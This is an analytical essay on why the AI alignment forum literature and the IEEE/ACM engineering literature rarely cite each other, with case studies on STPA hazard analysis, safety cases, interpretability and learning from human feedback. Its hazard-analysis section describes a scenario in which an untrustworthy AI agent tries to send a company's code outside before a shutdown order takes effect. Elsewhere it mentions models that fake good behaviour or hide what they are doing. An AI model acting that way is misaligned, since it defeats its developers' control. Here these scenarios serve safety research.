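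The sharpest contrast is between the two co-authorship studies. Roytburg and Miller report an assortativity coefficient of about 0.66, while the doctoral students report 0.087. Roytburg and Miller group authors into safety and ethics researchers, whereas the doctoral students group them by type of institution. An interpretability paper by a Berkeley professor and an Anthropic researcher would therefore raise the first coefficient, because both are safety authors, and lower the second, because one works at a university and the other at a company. Both results could be right, since universities and companies can work together closely on safety while safety and ethics researchers work apart. Neither study labels authors by whether they publish at engineering venues or on the forums.

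Definitions of safety also differ widely between the studies. The doctoral students chose 200 papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept 383 in their 2025 review, and ETO counted 45,000 articles. A small set of papers chosen by insiders tends to look close-knit because its authors are people the insiders know. A very broad collection tends to look fragmented because it includes people who work on unrelated problems and have no reason to cite each other.

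The amount of software-testing research that counts as AI safety work depends heavily on how safety work is defined. One of Toner and Acharya's eight clusters consisted of 781 papers, mainly on testing and verifying machine-learning systems, and they judged about 79 per cent of these relevant to AI safety. Gros and colleagues, who defined an interest in safety by citations to 44 works, found nine papers in all of software engineering's main conferences and journals. Both counts can be correct if researchers who test AI systems do work that matters for safety but don't cite the long-term safety literature. The lack of citations could mean that the two groups are missing work useful to each other, or it could be harmless if the 44 works contain little that helps with testing software. Neither study compared the two groups' problems closely enough to settle this.

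Another limitation is that neither of the studies that use citations is recent. Toner and Acharya's clusters date from before August 2021, and Gros and colleagues' count ends in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The studies that cover the rapid growth since then measure co-authorship, text or numbers of papers. Any earlier gap in citations may have closed as safety became a common topic at machine-learning conferences, or widened as each community produced more papers than its members could read. Gros and colleagues have published their list of 44 works, so anyone could repeat their count on later papers.

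## Why the two literatures rarely cite each other

The evidence for a citation gap is indirect. Part of any gap is to be expected, because a roboticist has no reason to cite a post about decision theory. Researchers and journalists have blamed the rest on slow publishing, career incentives, citation rules, paywalls, vocabulary and social distance. Dates and interviews show that publishing is slow and that some kinds of publication help a career more than others. The evidence for the other causes is thinner, and no study has tested whether any of the six reduces citations.

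### Speed

*ACM Computing Surveys* received "AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey" by Ji and colleagues in December 2024, accepted it in September 2025, and put it online in November, 11 months after receiving it. A member of the Alignment Forum can publish a post within minutes of finishing it.

Careful refereeing causes some of the delay. ACM requires reports from at least three independent reviewers. If a paper needs major revisions, independent reviewers should read it again, generally including those who found the first version unacceptable.

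Some delays are much longer. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on AI or human-computer interaction, mostly academics and doctoral students. One had a paper rejected after two years in review. Another waited almost two years for an accepted article to appear online because of a pandemic backlog.

Conferences are faster, but still too slow for some safety researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the quickest take about three months, which in frontier AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, told the same outlet that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel there is no time to write papers.

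Delay could reduce citations in both directions. A paper can cite only what its authors had seen when they last revised it, and a forum debate may be over before an engineer's answer passes review. A former neuroscientist who now publishes on LessWrong called the wait for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas" in a comment on Krueger's *Publish or Perish* (2023), a post that urged alignment researchers to publish in academic venues.

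But many engineers get around the delay by posting preprints. The Ji survey was on arXiv about two years before the journal published it. Two people Zhou and colleagues interviewed post preprints of their papers for CSCW, an ACM conference on collaborative work, because its reviews take longer than those of other conferences in their field. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time of a machine-learning conference, people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter.

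Delay also can't explain why papers leave out older work. Alexander Turner's post on side effects has been free to read since 2018, so slow review can't be why a 2026 paper fails to cite it. If delay were the main cause, engineering papers would neglect new forum posts but cite older ones about as readily as they cite other old work. This could be checked using the dates of the citations.

### Careers and funding

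Academic employers and funders reward refereed papers. A master's student told Zhou and colleagues that getting a job now takes three or more papers at leading conferences, and five of the 15 interviewees complained that preprints get too little formal recognition. But one doctoral student said that industry employers look at papers still under review, and an assistant professor thought preprints helped early-career researchers win grants and fellowships. The founders of the Alignment Journal similarly argue in *An Alignment Journal* that experts get little reward for commenting on forum posts and preprints, because universities regard such review as informal.

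These rewards mainly affect where people publish, but they could also affect what people cite. A CHI author has to satisfy CHI's referees, who know the human-computer interaction literature and can ask for more citations to it. Referees from outside the field had even told one interviewee to cite irrelevant work. A referee who doesn't read the Alignment Forum is unlikely to object when a paper doesn't cite it. This explanation seems plausible, but the interviews don't show how often referees influence citations in these ways.

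Forum authors don't have to satisfy referees. In *Publish or Perish*, David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, described how safety researchers outside academia responded when urged to publish at machine-learning conferences. They said they could already talk to everyone they wanted to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy to learn. Krueger proposed that funders make grants conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can follow. Transformer presents the three excuses as what such researchers tend to say, but Krueger called his dialogue a stylised version of a few conversations, so it is weak evidence about the whole community.

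Commenters on Krueger's post disagreed about whether this is a mistake. One reader replied that thousands of people already work under such conditions and asked what a dozen more would add. A full-time alignment researcher argued that, for some people, preparing results for a machine-learning conference would at least halve the research they do, especially if it changed which projects they chose. A commenter who writes for both journals and forums answered that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people. Researchers who consider only how publishing affects them will therefore publish less than would be good for the field.

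Forum posts probably leave out engineering papers because nobody on the forum side requires a literature search, and readers who don't know the engineering work won't notice its absence. The incentive to publish is probably too weak as well, but the arguments about incentives and time concern writing papers, which takes months. Finding and citing related work may take an afternoon, so a lack of time to write for CHI is a poor excuse for not citing CHI papers.

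Krueger also suggested, "cynically", that leaving work unpublished protects it from competition, because newcomers have to go through the people who did it. Commenters objected that anyone can read a forum post, and that an idea published only on LessWrong is easier to steal and earns its author fewer citations. One thought it much more likely that people find academic formatting and review tedious and so exaggerate the burden. Krueger replied that researchers can avoid competition this way without intending to.

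Safety funders could change these incentives, since they pay for much of the work. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) It isn't clear how such funders weigh a conference paper against a forum post.

Companies have different incentives, and neither literature can cite results they don't release. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. Some researchers avoid projects they don't expect to get cleared.

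### Rules about preprints and web pages

Neither IEEE nor ACM forbids authors from citing preprints or web pages. IEEE's reference style includes a format for each, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published a paper by Ji and colleagues that cites seven forum posts and about 49 works labelled arXiv. IEEE's *Submission Policies* bar authors from submitting work that has appeared in another publication or is under review at one, but this rule doesn't apply to citations.

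Rules for reviewers may have more effect. CVPR, a computer vision conference that IEEE co-sponsors, told its reviewers in 2022 that posting a paper on arXiv did not break anonymity. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* prohibited them from searching the web for preprints to find out who had written a paper. A cautious reviewer might avoid searching at all, and so miss a preprint that the authors should have cited.

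The AI for Social Good workshop at ICLR in 2019 went further, stating in its *FAQ Reviewers* that arXiv papers were not prior work, because nobody had refereed them, and that authors did not have to cite them. This rule protects authors who can't keep up with everything on arXiv, but it also removes the penalty for ignoring preprints. But ICLR belongs to neither IEEE nor ACM, and one workshop's rule from seven years ago is poor evidence of what engineering referees expect now.

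Personal habits probably matter more than written rules. In an interview with Zhou and colleagues, an assistant professor recalled being asked to cite a preprint and wondering, "Why am I obligated to cite your preprint", when reviewers would have rejected it nine times out of ten. An associate professor also had doubts about citing arXiv papers. Both work on human-computer interaction, a field that publishes mainly in engineering venues. But they were two of 15 people, and most of the others thought neither preprints nor refereed papers were better by default.

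Engineers who are reluctant to cite a preprint can often cite its refereed version instead. Zhou and colleagues mention an estimate that about 77 per cent of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue. Most forum posts have no refereed version, so engineers who insist on refereed sources can't cite them. This preference would reduce citations to the forums much more than citations to arXiv. But a citation index would show the same pattern if its software failed to match references to forum posts.

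arXiv's 2025 rule on surveys and position papers could affect both sides. If the policy in *Attention Authors* had been in force in 2023, Ji and colleagues could not have posted their survey in the computer science section until its acceptance in September 2025, at least 20 months later than they did. Forum authors would have had to wait all that time for a survey that could have led them to engineering papers. On the other hand, the rule gives authors more reason to send surveys to journals that engineers read.

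Moderators' treatment of position papers probably hurts the forums more. Many Forum posts argue for a way of thinking about a problem and report no experiment, so a moderator could easily class them as position papers and reject them.

### Access

IEEE sells access to most of its papers by subscription. Someone at a university may never notice this, but an independent alignment researcher has to buy the paper, find a free copy or do without. One professor told Zhou and colleagues that she had to pay to read her own articles, and that lawmakers and others outside universities don't usually have subscriptions. A postdoctoral researcher who couldn't afford the open-access fee used preprints instead. When Krueger suggested that forum authors had put a moat around their research, a commenter replied that paywalled journals were the more obvious moat.

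ACM made its Digital Library open access in January 2026, so its papers there are no longer behind a paywall. IEEE has some open-access journals, such as *IEEE Access*, but has made no comparable change.

Forum posts are free, so paywalls can explain only why forum authors don't cite engineers. They don't explain even that very well, because many engineers post free copies of their papers. Paywalls probably matter most for older IEEE papers and for fields where preprints are less common. ACM made its papers free to read in January 2026, which makes it possible to test whether paywalls are an important cause. If they are, forum authors should have begun citing ACM papers more often after that date, while their citations to IEEE's subscription papers stayed about the same. It may take another year or two for enough citations to build up.

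### Vocabulary

Researchers usually search for related work by keyword, so they can miss a paper that describes their problem in other terms. A forum author who searches for "corrigible" may not find a robotics paper about accepting human intervention. Reviewers may not catch the omission either. One professor whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed said that reviewers search with keywords from the submission itself, which would lead them to the literature the author had already found.

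In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller pair terms that the two fields use for related problems. Ethics researchers write about transparency and safety researchers about interpretability, and both are trying to deal with opaque models. The paper also pairs accountability with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. This second pair is looser, because the different words partly reflect different problems. Accountability researchers often want to know which person or institution is responsible for a harm, and a better method of supervising a model won't settle that.

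Two groups also sometimes use the same word for different problems. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property of a system that they can verify with tests. Ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the system's objective represents. A FAccT author and a Forum author might each search for "alignment", find the other's work, and reasonably decide it is about something else.

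The word "safety" is no clearer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the way AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their field doesn't fit well with the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Much research at IEEE and ACM conferences would count as AI safety on that view.

Much of the forums' vocabulary developed outside engineering venues, so an engineer can be an expert on a problem and still not know what forum authors call it. In the comments on *Publish or Perish*, the alignment researcher who objected to Krueger's proposal defended jargon by comparing alignment to climate modelling, where specialists make faster progress by using jargon with each other and leave it to others to explain the results. This is a fair point about most research, but climate modellers use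 much the same jargon in their blogs as in their journals.

Differences in vocabulary are a plausible cause, but nobody has counted the citations they prevent. Their effect may also be smaller in 2026 than it was in 2020, because researchers can now describe a problem to a language model in ordinary words and ask for papers from any field.

### Social ties and assumptions about risk

Researchers hear about much of what they read from people they know. Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement to do good as effectively as possible) and existential risk have merged into one community. They studied its forums, careers advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, these activities both recruit members and produce the community's knowledge. A student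 might join a reading group, find a career through it, and later learn about new research from the same people's forums without coming across an ICRA paper.

Someone shared the paper on LessWrong, where it drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find the main point, the person who posted the link explained that somebody else had written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting. Nobody discussed the argument. It would be unfair to judge the community's reaction by one link, but a peer-reviewed critique can evidently appear on LessWrong without starting a discussion.

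Transformer describes the social side in more detail. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends and partners who work in the same office or at a leading AI company. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone already known than to vet a stranger. Most fields work partly like this, but safety research may differ because university departments bring in people trained elsewhere, while a small community that trains, funds and hires its own members has fewer chances to meet outsiders.

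Engineers and other academics have also avoided the safety community. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has also written that some claims made on LessWrong lead established academics to think its users know too little to see their own mistakes. A researcher who thinks this will hesitate to cite even a good LessWrong post.

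Disagreement about risk may add to the distrust. Roytburg and Miller report that ethics researchers object that attention to unlikely future catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that are already happening. Some engineers find ethics researchers' recommendations too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller suggest that these tensions underlie the separation they found in co-authorship, but they did not test this. The dispute also has little bearing on ICRA or ICSE, where most authors work on neither social justice nor existential risk.

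The two groups may also want different evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do on average, whereas alignment researchers have to show that it won't do something disastrous even once. For this purpose, the 0.1 per cent of cases a system gets wrong matter more than the 99.9 per cent it gets right. A forum author who takes this view might dismiss an engineering paper that reports only a high success rate.

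Yet the same view gives forum authors a reason to read more engineering research. Navaie takes examples from aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where engineers have long had to show that rare failures are rare enough. IEEE has published on such systems for decades. Alignment researchers and safety engineers both worry about worst cases, so if they still ignore each other, it is more likely because they expect different things from future AI than because they want different kinds of proof.

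Social explanations may fit the past better than the present. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Most of this year's safety papers at machine-learning conferences name no established safety organisation. Their authors may not know anyone from the forums, but they have less reason to be hostile to people there.

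### Routes between the two literatures

The most direct way to connect the two literatures is to publish the same idea in both, as Turner did by turning a Forum post into a preprint and then into a paper in ACM's proceedings. Most of the difficulty is in the rewriting. In the comments on *Publish or Perish*, the person who wrote another post, "Your posts should be on Arxiv", said that a forum post that already looks like a paper can take less than an hour to submit. Other posts need reformatting, and arXiv may still refuse them. A sceptic suspected that arXiv mainly wants work that represents at least 100 hours of research, whatever it looks like. Another commenter had turned two pieces into full preprints and thought it clearly worthwhile, but both needed significant rewriting and expansion.

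One commenter proposed that someone work full time converting the best forum posts into papers. This specialist would learn the publication rules once, and researchers could continue their own work. The proposal seems sensible for posts that already contain a finished result. It would work less well for posts that lack a literature review, because someone who knows the subject would have to write one. The review is also the part most likely to add citations to engineering papers.

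Some people already work on both sides. The alignment researcher who disagreed with Krueger argued that academics who worry about existential risk, such as Krueger and the staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, translate forum ideas for computer scientists all the time, so good ideas will get out eventually. This researcher also talks to neuroscientists regularly without publishing in their journals, and believes that more of them know the work than would have read a paper. A critic replied that few people are that proactive and that newcomers without a publication record struggle to be taken seriously. Relying on a few such people is also risky because any of them may move on to other work.

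Surveys can partly connect the two literatures. An engineer who reads the Ji survey will find forum posts in its references, and a forum author will find IEEE and ACM papers. But a reader who cites the survey instead of the original works links to the other literature only through the survey.

A shared conference could bring authors from the two literatures together in person. SaTML is probably the most natural engineering venue for forum authors who work on attacks, monitoring or control. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) aims to bring safety and ethics researchers together. Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their paper for its members, call for more shared venues and research programmes. However, IASEAI is better placed to help FAccT authors than roboticists, and neither conference has data showing that attendees go on to cite each other.

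Grants can reach researchers whom conferences don't. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, which leaves private donors to fund much of it. The British government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million alignment fund in 2025 that was open to academics. A grant to a robotics laboratory gives its members time to read about alignment, but they will still publish at ICRA and have to satisfy its referees. If funders want the two literatures to cite each other more, they could ask applicants to review earlier work from both, which would cost far less than requiring a conference paper.

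The new Alignment Journal addresses several of these causes. *An Alignment Journal* set out plans for DOIs, free access and reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. A reviewer also writes a public summary of each accepted paper, which should explain how it relates to earlier work. The founders planned to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. Under one proposed schedule, a reviewer would have four weeks to complete a standard review of a 20-page paper for $500, plus $100 for each week saved. The founders acknowledge that outsiders may find these payments odd or suspect researchers of pocketing charitable money.

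The journal's editors come from several fields. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked with Turner on the side-effects paper, and Benjamin Van Roy, a Fellow of IEEE. But for now the journal has kept its scope narrow and mostly theoretical. Riedel, a managing editor, warned that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal in a field with disputed boundaries. According to MacKinlay and colleagues, the journal will consider substantially extended conference papers, but adding the missing proofs is not enough. A paper's main claim must also remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. An ICRA author who has shown that one robot learns well from corrections would first have to find a general result behind the experiment.

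## What each side misses

A missing citation does harm only if the uncited work would have changed something. A few subjects allow a check, because both sides have worked on them and the dates show who started first. Engineers began much earlier on hazard analysis, safety cases and learning from human feedback. Forum authors were earlier on AI systems that learn the wrong goal or hide what they are doing. It is harder to say who was first in interpretability.

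Much of the older work appeared outside IEEE and ACM, in journals such as *Safety Science* or at language-processing conferences. So these cases are better evidence of whether research communities learn from each other than of whether papers from one group of publishers cite papers from another.

### Hazard analysis

Engineers who build aircraft or chemical plants try to list what could go wrong before it does. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they consider how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the losses to be avoided. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, which can be people, teams or programs, and marks the commands that pass between them. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong moment,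 or lasted for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out how each harmful case could happen.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a company that lets a possibly untrustworthy AI agent run its experiments. One danger it identifies is a shutdown order that comes too late, after the agent has tried to send the company's code outside. This can happen even when the switch works and the staff know how to use it, so an analyst who only looked for faulty parts could easily miss the problem.

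Researchers were discussing such methods for AI at ACM conferences several years ago. Roel Dobbe argued for system safety at FAccT in 2022. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, a 2023 CHI paper posted to arXiv in October 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people in industry about how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviews suggested that STPA and FMEA could add structure to this work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

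On the preprint side, Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They expected risk managers in other industries to find all ten obvious, but thought the review was useful because AI companies might not know them. STPA was one of the ten, but it received the weakest of three levels of endorsement. Risk matrices, which are tables of an event's likelihood against its severity, were among the techniques that received the strongest.

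Eight months later, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) published *Safety Cases*, one of the most influential preprints on how a company could justify releasing an advanced model. It cites Koessler and Schuett, but only for the general demand that developers show their systems are safe. Its six-step framework follows FMEA and similar methods, and FMEA is not among the ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett selected. The sixth step assesses how AI subsystems could cause a catastrophe by interacting, which makes the choice of FMEA more defensible, because supporters of STPA think FMEA misses interactions.

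Mylius read the safety frameworks that frontier AI companies had published by 2025 and found that they mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but did not describe in detail any systematic way to find hazards.

It is hard to establish how much harm this has done. Mylius describes a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects and concluded that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight by the company that ran the trial, and it concerns outages. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) is closer to the subject. It adapted STPA to the development and use of AI systems and found that the method could detect sources of harm in both. It also reports surprisingly little testing of such methods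 on AI, so the engineers had not finished that work themselves.

The omission may be innocent. Rismani and colleagues interviewed people who worried about products that treat users unfairly or otherwise harm them, while Clymer and colleagues worried about catastrophes, so a reader might well have thought the CHI paper irrelevant. But the steps of STPA are the same whatever loss the analyst specifies at the start, and Mylius had no difficulty applying them to a scenario from a preprint on controlling untrustworthy AI. The gap looks real but short-lived, since Mylius cites Dobbe's FAccT paper three years after it appeared, along with Koessler and Schuett and later work by Rismani.

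### Safety cases

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other British industries followed, often after disasters such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The regulator sets a goal, and the company has to show how it meets that goal. Engineers often draw the argument in goal structuring notation, a diagram with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

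Engineers were writing safety cases for machine learning by 2017, at first for automated driving. At ICSE in 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli presented "dynamic" safety cases, arguments that change along with the system they describe.

About a dozen of the 76 entries in the Clymer preprint's bibliography come from safety engineering and its regulators. They include two pieces by Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, and a 2016 study in *Safety Science* that Habli co-wrote. But the bibliography includes no earlier safety case for machine learning. It also omits the ICSE paper, even though Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds. In their conclusion, they write that there had been "not much rigorous published discussion" of how to justify the safety of advanced AI.

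Given their aims, researchers writing about general-purpose models were probably right not to cite the safety case for a pedestrian detector. The detector does one task in a known environment, and its safety case won't explain how to show that a general-purpose model isn't faking good behaviour. Habli and colleagues make the same distinction, between safety cases for a system in its setting and safety cases for a model's capabilities in isolation. The failure to cite the ICSE paper is harder to excuse, because keeping a safety argument up to date is much the same problem for a drone and a chatbot.

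Engineers picked up the new preprints quickly. A template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks appeared in November 2024, and by February 2025 Barrett, Fox and colleagues had applied an established assurance method to it in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. In March 2025, Habli and colleagues cited Clymer and at least four other preprints. They called this work "significant and essential" but objected that it dealt almost entirely with large-scale risks and included little about the products in which people would use the models.

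The sharpest criticism came from the University of York. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) list 13 documents on safety cases for frontier AI, from AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and independent researchers. They say that all of them draw on safety engineering in some way and that none had been through formal peer review. They think the preprints have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases while leaving out much of the method, so their complaint isn't about missing references.

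The preprints mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release, and they answer by looking for dangerous behaviour and not finding it. Their biggest omission is the rest of the system's life. Engineers argue that an aircraft engine is safe by pointing to decisions made from the first design onwards, and test results are only one part of that argument. Feakins and colleagues would also want to know, for example, whether the developer had removed material about biological weapons from the training data.

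This criticism is fair up to a point. Clymer and colleagues explicitly limited their framework to deployment and said that others could adapt it to decisions about training. Habli and colleagues admit that, given how developers make frontier models, designing them for safety is perhaps one of the hardest goals to achieve. Developers don't draw up a blueprint for a language model as engineers do for a turbine, but they do choose the training data and method, and a safety case could cover those choices.

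One of the smaller charges, which is easier to judge, concerns the cyberattack template. The template bases its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. A safety case is meant to provide that argument, and a referee who knew the notation would probably have asked for it.

The charge about "risk cases" is weaker. A risk case argues that a system is dangerous, and Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators read one alongside each safety case, as if putting the AI on trial. The International AI Safety Report, an expert report backed by many governments, repeated the idea. Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Discussions of the proposal should include that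 history. But Feakins and colleagues don't give the ministry's reasons, and an idea that didn't suit military aircraft might still suit AI companies with a strong interest in whether their systems are judged safe.

The preprint side has also repeated old criticisms of safety cases that safety engineers know well. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that companies should report on risks instead. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a forum post, similarly warns of false assurance and says that people assigned to argue for safety may reason towards the answer they want. A review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 found that safety cases could become a paper exercise, and Leveson criticised them in 2011. Clymer and colleagues cite both works, so these criticisms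 had reached the preprints, but each new critic seems to have had to work them out afresh.

Nobody can say how much harm all this has done, partly because the engineers' evidence is thin. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. Industries adopt them mostly because they seem sensible. Without evidence that a proper safety case makes a railway safer, engineers can hardly show that an incomplete one makes an AI system more dangerous.

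The York paper, in turn, leaves out a forum discussion relevant to a problem it raises. Engineers usually rate a risk by combining its probability with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues concede that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity would appear to be infinite. They turn to the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding precautions when the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This doesn't obviously help, because no precaution is out of proportion to an infinite loss. LessWrong users have argued about tiny chances of enormous losses since 2007, under the name "Pascal's mugging", but the York paper cites LessWrong only on another subject. The omission may not matter much, since forum users never settled the question either.

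Both literatures now appear in the same bibliographies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, from January 2026, cites an ICSE paper on measuring confidence in safety arguments alongside many preprints. Feakins and colleagues presented the York critique at IASEAI's second conference, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence hosts the published version, so the critique falls outside both literatures as defined here.

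### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. By the late 2010s, language processing had a community of these researchers, who published mostly at their field's conferences. A second community then formed among people who became interested through philosophical arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, and they called their work mechanistic interpretability. Strictly, the term means explaining a network through the causal steps of its computation. People also use it loosely for whatever the second community does, so two papers with the same method can have different labels depending on who wrote them.

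The best-known complaint about this came from inside the forums, in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* by Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT. In its 12 posts on the gap between interpretability research and tools that engineers can use, Casper argued that the safety community had renamed or repeated earlier work. When somebody replied with a post that defended restating old ideas in new terms, Casper agreed that this can be productive but saw no reason to be glad about "redundant work in isolation".

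One of Casper's two examples was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Casper thought the safety community's treatment of this had created "generational confusion and insularity". Machine-learning researchers had long studied how to disentangle the factors a network mixes together, and an influential 2013 review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in an IEEE journal, made this a central aim. A student who learned only the term "superposition" would not find that earlier research.

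This is too strong as an accusation of ignoring earlier work. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic researchers published on their own site in 2022, has a related-work section that discusses disentanglement, credits the Bengio review, and covers compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique for recovering a signal from fewer measurements than would seem necessary. Research on disentanglement also usually looks for a separate dimension for each factor, whereas superposition is about what happens when there are too many factors for that. The confusion Casper describes is more likely among readers who skip the related-work sections of the new papers.

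The other example was program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that does a given task. Casper argued that explaining a network mechanistically amounts to the same task, and that the safety community wasted effort on toy problems because it failed to see this. Program synthesis has a large literature at ACM's programming languages conferences, so this would be a real gap between the forums and the engineering venues. But program synthesis works best when a short program will do, and the computation inside a language model may have no short description. An interpretability researcher would have to use those methods successfully to show that neglecting them had held the field back.

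Casper had already tried to connect the literatures. With Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, he wrote *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works that appeared at SaTML in 2023. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review from the newer community, cites the survey, but to label a broad shift in the field towards studying a network's internals. The Clymer preprint discusses interpretability as one way to support a safety case and thanks Casper for comments, but does not cite the survey. The omission is harmless because the discussion is short and needs only an example or two.

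A better test of whether the citation gap does harm is whether the newer community repeated a mistake that others had already corrected. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed at NeurIPS that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave much the same result after the network's weights were scrambled, so those explanations can't reveal much about what the network has learned. From 2023 many safety researchers used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's overlapping concepts. In January 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders also produced plausible-looking concepts from networks with random weights. One critic on the forums thought that the method's failures should have surprised nobody, and that researchers would have noticed them sooner if they had read more widely. But Anthropic's main 2023 paper on the method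 had included a comparison with a randomised network, so the leading researchers already knew the lesson, though many of those who followed them apparently didn't apply it.

This case only partly fits the divide between engineering venues and the forums. Bengio's review and the SaTML survey appeared in IEEE venues, but most of the neglected work came from machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The hostility has also eased since Casper's posts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, including Casper.

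### Human feedback

Roboticists and researchers in human-computer interaction studied how people teach and judge machines years before AI companies began training language models on human preferences.

Two conference papers give reasons not to take people's feedback at face value. At an IEEE conference in 2006, Andrea Thomaz, Guy Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal described an experiment in which people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by rewarding or punishing it. The robot's algorithm treated each reward as a judgement of its last action, but people often used rewards to encourage what they wanted it to do next. In a 2003 CHI paper, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of a film website to re-rate films and showed some of them a predicted rating. The new ratings moved towards the prediction, even when the researchers had deliberately made it wrong.

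Other work looked at how robots could ask better questions. At the 2012 ACM/IEEE conference on human-robot interaction, Maya Cakmak and Thomaz compared three kinds of question a robot could ask its teacher. It could ask whether it had done something correctly, ask for a demonstration, or ask whether a particular feature of the task mattered.

Paul Christiano and colleagues knew much of the earlier work when they wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 NeurIPS paper that brought human feedback into alignment research. They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by having people compare pairs of short video clips, and wrote that their method followed the same basic approach as earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues. They also cited Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's 2009 ACM conference paper on a system that learned from a person's approval. They tried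 to choose informative questions by asking about the clips on which their models disagreed most, but this made the results worse on some tasks.

The older references dropped out as the method moved to language. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the approach used in ChatGPT, traces the method to Christiano's 2017 paper and another from 2018. Readers will think the subject began in 2017 unless they look up that year's paper and find its citation of Knox and Stone. Authors in every field shorten their histories like this, and no rule requires a paper to cite the sources of its sources. However, a count of direct citations between language-model papers and robotics would understate the contact between them.

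Nobody seems to have counted how many language-model papers use the older findings, but some of those findings clearly don't apply. People who compare answers for an AI company see finished text, usually don't watch the model learn, and have no next action to encourage, so the 2006 result is of little use to their employer. The CHI result on films is more relevant because some companies now show raters another model's criticism of an answer. A rater who has just read a confident criticism is in much the same position as a film fan who has just seen a predicted rating.

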